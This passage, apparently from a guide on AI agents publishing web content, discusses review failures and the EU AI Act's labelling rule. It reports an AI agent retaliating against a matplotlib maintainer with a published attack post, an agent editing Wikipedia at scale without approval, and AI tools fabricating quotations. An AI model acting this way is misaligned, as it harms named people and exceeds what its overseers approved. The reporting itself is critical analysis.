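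Unchecked text does harm in several ways. A false statement about ingredients can make a customer ill. An invented source makes a false statement look verified. Defamation, a false claim that damages a reputation, hurts a person who may never have visited the site. An edit can change the meaning of an old page without anyone noticing, as when the bakery's "organic flour" became "certified organic". A site can also publish hundreds of pages that are accurate but useless.

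### Who was meant to check

In most of the well-known cases, AI only wrote the text, and a person put it online:

| Case | What wrote the text | Who was meant to check it | Why the check failed | Could the AI publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer reading list, May 2025 | AI, for a syndicated writer | The writer, the syndicate and the newspapers | Each relied on the one before | No |
| Attack on a software maintainer, February 2026 | An agent | Its operator, after publication | The operator left the agent to itself | Yes |
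| Ars Technica quotations, February 2026 | AI tools, for a reporter | The reporter and the editors | Apparently nobody compared the quotations with the source | No |
| Wikipedia articles, March 2026 | An agent | Wikipedia's volunteers, before any bot starts work | Nobody applied for their approval | Yes |
| "Bogus Bylines", reported October 2026 | ChatGPT, for people using false names | The editors of about a dozen outlets | At least one trusted a familiar supplier | No |

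Draft-only access would have kept the agent's attack on the maintainer unpublished unless its operator chose to publish it. The same restriction would not have affected the reading list, because people published that through the usual channels.

### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain it, rejected the change because the project requires a human to take part in new contributions. The agent then researched Shambaugh and attacked him in a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog.

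The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh (2026) quotes the operator's account in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator ran the agent on OpenClaw, software for running AI agents, and told it to find and fix bugs in scientific programs. The operator also told it to blog often, so that the operator could read about its work there instead of getting messages. As a result, the operator's first chance to check a post came after it was public.

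When the agent mentioned a comment it had received, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication. Nobody can verify this. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent.

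Those odds are the judgement of the person attacked, but the agent's activity record gives them some support. Shambaugh found that the agent worked for 59 hours without a long break and posted the attack eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was doing the work, but much weaker evidence about whose idea the attack was, since a person could have given the order at any point.

The operator had described the agent's character in a file that the agent could also edit. The file included the line "Don't stand down" and a rule against leaking private information. Shambaugh was struck by how tame it was, since it contained no order to harm anyone. An owner who tells an agent to write "with strong opinions" could easily get a similar post about a competitor.

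An approval request might not have helped much, because someone who tells an agent not to ask will probably approve every request or turn the requests off. Even after the agent reported angry reactions to the post, the operator only told it to act more professionally. The agent kept running for another six days. It published an apology, but the attack stayed online.

The post also persuaded people. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments they had seen online took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked directly to its blog. The estimate is rough, and Shambaugh had a stake in the dispute, but it is easy to believe because few people who read an accusation look for the reply.

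The Wikipedia case involved less personal harm. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) identifies the agent's operator as the technology chief of Covexent. The agent, TomWikiAssist, began editing in the first week of March and researched and wrote new articles by itself. Wikipedia's editors blocked it for running bot scripts without approval. According to Gizmodo, the agent conceded on its blog that the block was fair because it had been "editing at scale" without applying for approval. It had also filed a conduct complaint against human editors, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, which gave the volunteers more text to deal with.

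### When everyone relies on somebody else's check

A writer used AI to help compile a summer reading list, which King Features distributed and the *Chicago Sun-Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* published. Only five of the 15 books were real (KPBS, 2025). The list included "The Rainmakers", a nonexistent novel about artificial rain in the American West, and credited it to Percival Everett, who had just won a Pulitzer Prize.

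The writer admitted to Bauder (2025) of the Associated Press that he hadn't double-checked the AI's output, and King Features fired him. He also told NPR that the *Sun-Times* was not to blame because it trusted the content it bought (*How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers*, 2025). That view is generous to the newspaper, whose parent company acknowledged that it had historically relied on its content partners, as TribLive reported. A careless human writer could therefore have got invented books into print in the same way.

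On 13 February, the technology site Ars Technica published an article about the attack on Shambaugh that included quotations he had never written. Two days later, the site replaced the article with an apology, *Editor’s Note* (2026), which blamed an AI tool for the quotations and called them a serious failure of the site's standards. The site's written policy already required staff to label AI-generated material clearly, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*.

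The reporter had used ChatGPT and an experimental tool based on Claude Code, according to the OECD's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026). Shambaugh's blog blocks AI programs from reading it, and Shambaugh guesses that a tool couldn't open the page and made up plausible quotations instead. If so, searching the blog for one of the quotations would have been enough to catch the mistake.

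*The New York Times* made a similar mistake when it printed an AI-written summary of Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre's views as a direct quotation (Tobitt, 2026, *AI in journalism*). An editor who knew Poilievre's opinions might have found nothing odd in it, because a good summary sounds like something the person would say. To catch the error, an editor would have had to compare the quotation with his original words.

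Some publishers check the text but not the person submitting it. The Mississippi Free Press ran an AI-written column credited to a writer who didn't exist, and became suspicious only when the invoice had a different name on it. In the "Bogus Bylines" campaign, which OpenAI described in October 2026, an operation based in Iran placed nearly 100 articles under seven invented names. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT is already being weaponized to publish war propaganda in US newsrooms* reports that the operators had ChatGPT compare each draft with an outlet's submission rules. One Florida publisher didn't verify the writer because the article came through an organisation the paper had worked with for years.

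Readers can't assume that a published story had an editor. On 25 June 2026, a site named The Editorial published a story about a company that had bought 47 weekly newspapers in Alabama and closed them all. No such company existed. The roughly 1,900-word story claimed that 1819 News, a real conservative news site, had paid $3.2 million for the papers. In Cubaperiodistas' *¿Murieron 47 periódicos de Alabama en un solo día* (2026), a media journalist recounts seeing that 18 people they followed had shared the story within a few hours.

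The Editorial withdrew the story a few days later over "fabricated specifics not supported by sources", and then the site disappeared, according to BirminghamWatch's *Another phony story. But (surprise!) some people still trust the media*. It is unclear whether a person or a program posted the story, but either way 1819 News was left with a damaging falsehood in circulation and no publisher to correct it. At Ars Technica, by contrast, an editor apologised publicly and readers knew who was to blame.

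None of these cases involves an agent quietly altering an old page, but that probably doesn't mean such changes are rare. Readers noticed the invented books because a newspaper printed a whole list of them at once, whereas they may never notice a changed sentence on a page from 2019.

### More edits and less time for each

The expected number of errors that reach visitors is N × p × (1 − c), where N is the number of edits the agent makes, p is the share of edits that contain an error, and c is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches.

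Suppose an agent makes 10 edits a week to the bakery's site, 5% of them contain an error, and the owner catches 80% of the errors. Then 10 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.1 errors go live each week, or about five a year. If the agent makes 100 edits a week and the two percentages stay the same, one error goes live each week. An owner might accept this increase, since it is proportional to the number of edits.

But the time available to review each edit shrinks as the number of edits grows. An owner with one hour a week for reviewing can spend six minutes on each of 10 edits but only 36 seconds on each of 100. The table assumes that the owner would catch half of all errors by spending a minute and a half on each edit, and that each extra minute catches fewer additional errors. (The formula is c = t / (t + 1.5), where c is the share of errors caught and t is the number of minutes per edit.) All of these numbers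 are invented for illustration.

| Edits a week | Time for each | Share of errors caught | Errors caught a week | Errors live a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 min | 80% | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 3 min | 67% | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 50 | 1 min 12 s | 44% | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 36 s | 29% | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| 200 | 18 s | 17% | 1.7 | 8.3 |

Going from 10 edits to 100 now multiplies the published errors by about 36. The owner catches more errors as the volume rises, but on these assumptions can never catch more than two a week with one hour of review, so nearly every further error is published.

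The owner could try to make up for this with more review time or a better agent. Spending six minutes reviewing each of 100 edits would take ten hours a week, more than many owners would have spent doing the work themselves. To publish only 0.1 errors a week with one hour of review, the owner would need an agent that made a mistake in about one edit in 700, instead of one in 20. Models are improving quickly, so that rate may be realistic for replacing a telephone number, but it is much harder to achieve for a post full of names and dates.

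Dividing the hour unevenly is more practical. Suppose 10 of the 100 edits concern allergens, prices or named people. If the owner spends three minutes on each of these and 20 seconds on each of the others, the serious errors that go live fall from about 0.36 a week to 0.17. Total errors rise slightly, from 3.6 to 3.8, because the owner misses more trivial ones, but most owners would gladly accept that.

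The formula treats all errors as equally easy to spot, but they aren't. A misspelt word stands out even to somebody in a hurry, while an invented novel doesn't if it has a sensible plot and is attributed to a real author. Language models are good at producing errors of this second kind, so an owner's catch rate for typos is a poor guide to their catch rate for false facts.

Some publishers already work at volumes where these limits matter. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, counted at least 52 articles under one name on the business site Quartz on 8 October, on subjects ranging from dog breeds to the energy sector. Waugh put the reporter's daily output at around 20,000 words. Producing and reviewing 52 articles in an eight-hour day leaves about nine minutes for each. One person could read 20,000 words in well over an hour at an ordinary pace, but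 checking the facts in 52 articles on unrelated subjects would take much longer.

### What counts as review in EU law

European Union law now treats AI-written text differently depending on whether a person has reviewed it. Under Article 50(4) of the AI Act, people and organisations that use AI professionally must disclose its involvement when they publish AI-generated or AI-altered text meant to inform the public on matters of public interest. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The EU postponed other deadlines in the Act in July but not this one, as the law firm COBALT (2026) notes.

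A publisher doesn't need the label if the text has undergone human review or editorial control, and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, explain how the Commission interprets these two conditions.

Much of what a small business publishes falls outside the rule. A post about new opening hours does little to inform public debate, and the European Commission (2026) excludes advertisements and product descriptions, except for claims about subjects such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. A bakery that lets an agent write "our rye loaf lowers cholesterol" may therefore be covered. A local news site that posts an AI summary of a town council's decision is covered unless somebody reviews the summary.

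The Commission defines human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge and judgement, with fact-checking as the minimum. A spelling check or the existence of an editorial policy isn't enough, and a second AI model can't do the review. Editorial control requires someone with the authority to change or reject the text because of its content.

Editorial responsibility means that someone has ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. The Commission expects that person's identity and contact details to be easy to find. MJ Rathbun's anonymous operator would have had trouble meeting this condition even if they had read every post.

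Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, the limit is the lower of the two, so a bakery with a turnover of €400,000 could be fined at most €12,000. Publishers can also sign a voluntary code of practice, which commits them to a policy for human review or editorial control before publication (IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*).

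The exemption applies only to the labelling requirement. A site may publish AI-written text that nobody has read if it clearly discloses the AI's role, so labelled text can still be false.

### Whether one click is a review

The Commission rules out "cursory editorial approval without substantive engagement", which describes an owner who clicks "Approve" after seeing only a post's title. The click can complete a review if the owner has first read the post and looked up its claims.

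WordPress.com receives the same call from both owners, so its log would do little to show a regulator that someone had reviewed a post. The log could even hurt the publisher's case, since fifty posts published in ten minutes would be good evidence that nobody had read them. A publisher who relies on the exemption would do better to keep the marked-up draft or a short note of the sources the reviewer checked.

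The Commission treats the exemption as void if AI makes a substantive change after an editor has signed off. If a news site's editor checks an article on Monday and an agent rewrites two paragraphs for clarity on Tuesday, the site must label the article or, presumably, have somebody review it again. Correcting a comma shouldn't count as substantive, but rewriting a sentence for clarity can easily change what it claims.

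This is a problem for the maintenance that owners most want to delegate. An agent that works through a site's old articles every week could cause hundreds of pages to lose the exemption, and nobody would notice unless the platform recorded which version a person had last reviewed. A publisher can avoid most of the problem by limiting such an agent to links, image descriptions and formatting.

The guidelines are the Commission's first interpretation of the Act. The Commission may revise them, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently. A publisher who reviews content by reading and fact-checking it would probably still comply in either case.

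### What Google and Wikipedia restrict

Google judges pages by their purpose and whether they help the people who find them, not by whether anyone reviewed them. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) defines "scaled content abuse" as generating many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings, whether people, software or both produced them. Sullivan and Nelson (2023), writing for Google's search quality team, had already stated that appropriate use of AI was within the rules.

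Google warns site owners that using AI to produce many pages "without adding value for users" may break the policy. Sites that break it can fall in the search rankings or disappear from them, according to Gizmodo, and Google uses automated systems and sometimes human reviewers to find them. Google gives similar guidance to the people who rate its search results. It lists using automated tools as a low-effort way to make many pages of little value as one example of abuse, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Generative AI Mentions In Google's Search Quality Rater Guidelines*.

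A publisher can satisfy one of these rules and break the other. Google might treat 300 near-identical pages, each about cakes for a different village, as spam even if the bakery's owner had carefully reviewed them and every fact was right. A single false article about public health that nobody had reviewed before publication would need a label in the EU but wouldn't be scaled content abuse. Correcting existing pages carries little risk under Google's policy because it doesn't add new ones.

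Wikipedia is much stricter. On 20 March 2026, its volunteers banned the use of language models to generate or rewrite articles, with a few exceptions (404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*). The ban covers AI-written articles even if a person has checked every fact. One exception lets editors ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing and adopt some of them "after human review", if the model adds no content of its own, according to Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*.

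A ban suits an encyclopedia whose volunteers have to clean up after each other, but it would make less sense on WordPress.com, where owners write for their own sites and bear most of the consequences. Any host can still set terms stricter than the law, so owners should read their host's terms before letting an agent publish in bulk.

### Whether the web is filling with unread text

Critics fear that agents will produce text faster than people can read it, let alone correct it. Ilyas Lebleu, the editor who proposed Wikipedia's new rule, told Reporters' Lab that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day", but the volunteers who check its work can't work around the clock. The operator also saves time by unfairly leaving strangers to find the mistakes.

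We News uses AI personas, with invented names and pictures of what look like real people, to rewrite news for more than 100 Canadian cities. The Canadian Press' *AI ‘journalists’ start to appear in Canada* reports that a detection company examined just over 200 articles by one persona and judged them to be AI-written and based on other outlets' reporting. We News labels its personas as AI, but when The Canadian Press tried to reach a human there, the email bounced.

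Supporters of AI publishing can reply that nobody checked most of the web before AI, either. Small businesses leave old prices online for years, and the *Sun-Times* would have printed a human's mistakes from King Features just as readily. Sullivan and Nelson point out that publishers used automation long before language models. An agent can also do work that people had neglected, such as describing images for blind visitors.

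Publishing an agent's work without close review is easier to justify for repairs than for new text. Suppose 60 pages show a telephone number that no longer works. An agent that gets 5% of its edits wrong would correct 57 of them and leave three with a bad number, so the site would be far better off even if nobody reviewed the work. If the same agent wrote 60 new posts at the same error rate, it would add three false pages to the site. Whether the other 57 posts make up for that depends on whether anybody wanted them.

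Edits can also introduce errors into pages that were correct. An agent asked to "update" the bakery's allergen list could replace accurate information with false information. Human-written text also goes unchecked, which is a good reason to review more of it but doesn't make a false allergen list any safer.

Current measurements don't settle the dispute. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, counted nearly 1,300 AI-generated news sites in 16 languages in May 2025, according to beSpacific's *AI-generated news sites spout viral slop from forgotten URLs*, which cites Nieman Lab. If each site published 50 articles a day, together they would produce about two million a month, compared with 70 million posts a month on WordPress.com alone. But the count is well over a year old and leaves out shops, blogs and established outlets that use AI.

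Such figures are evidence that many sites are built around AI text. They don't establish that most new text on the web is AI-written, and they can't establish that it was published without review. Detection software estimates whether AI wrote a text, but it can't determine whether an editor then checked the facts, and it sometimes mistakes human writing for AI text.

Counting errors would be more useful than counting AI text. A researcher could check the facts in a random sample of pages before and after agents edited them, and report how many became more accurate and how many less. The EU's rule may also make it possible to check whether people are reviewing AI-written articles. Since August, a European news site that publishes such an article without a label is in effect claiming that a person has reviewed it, and anyone can test that claim by looking up the article's quotations.
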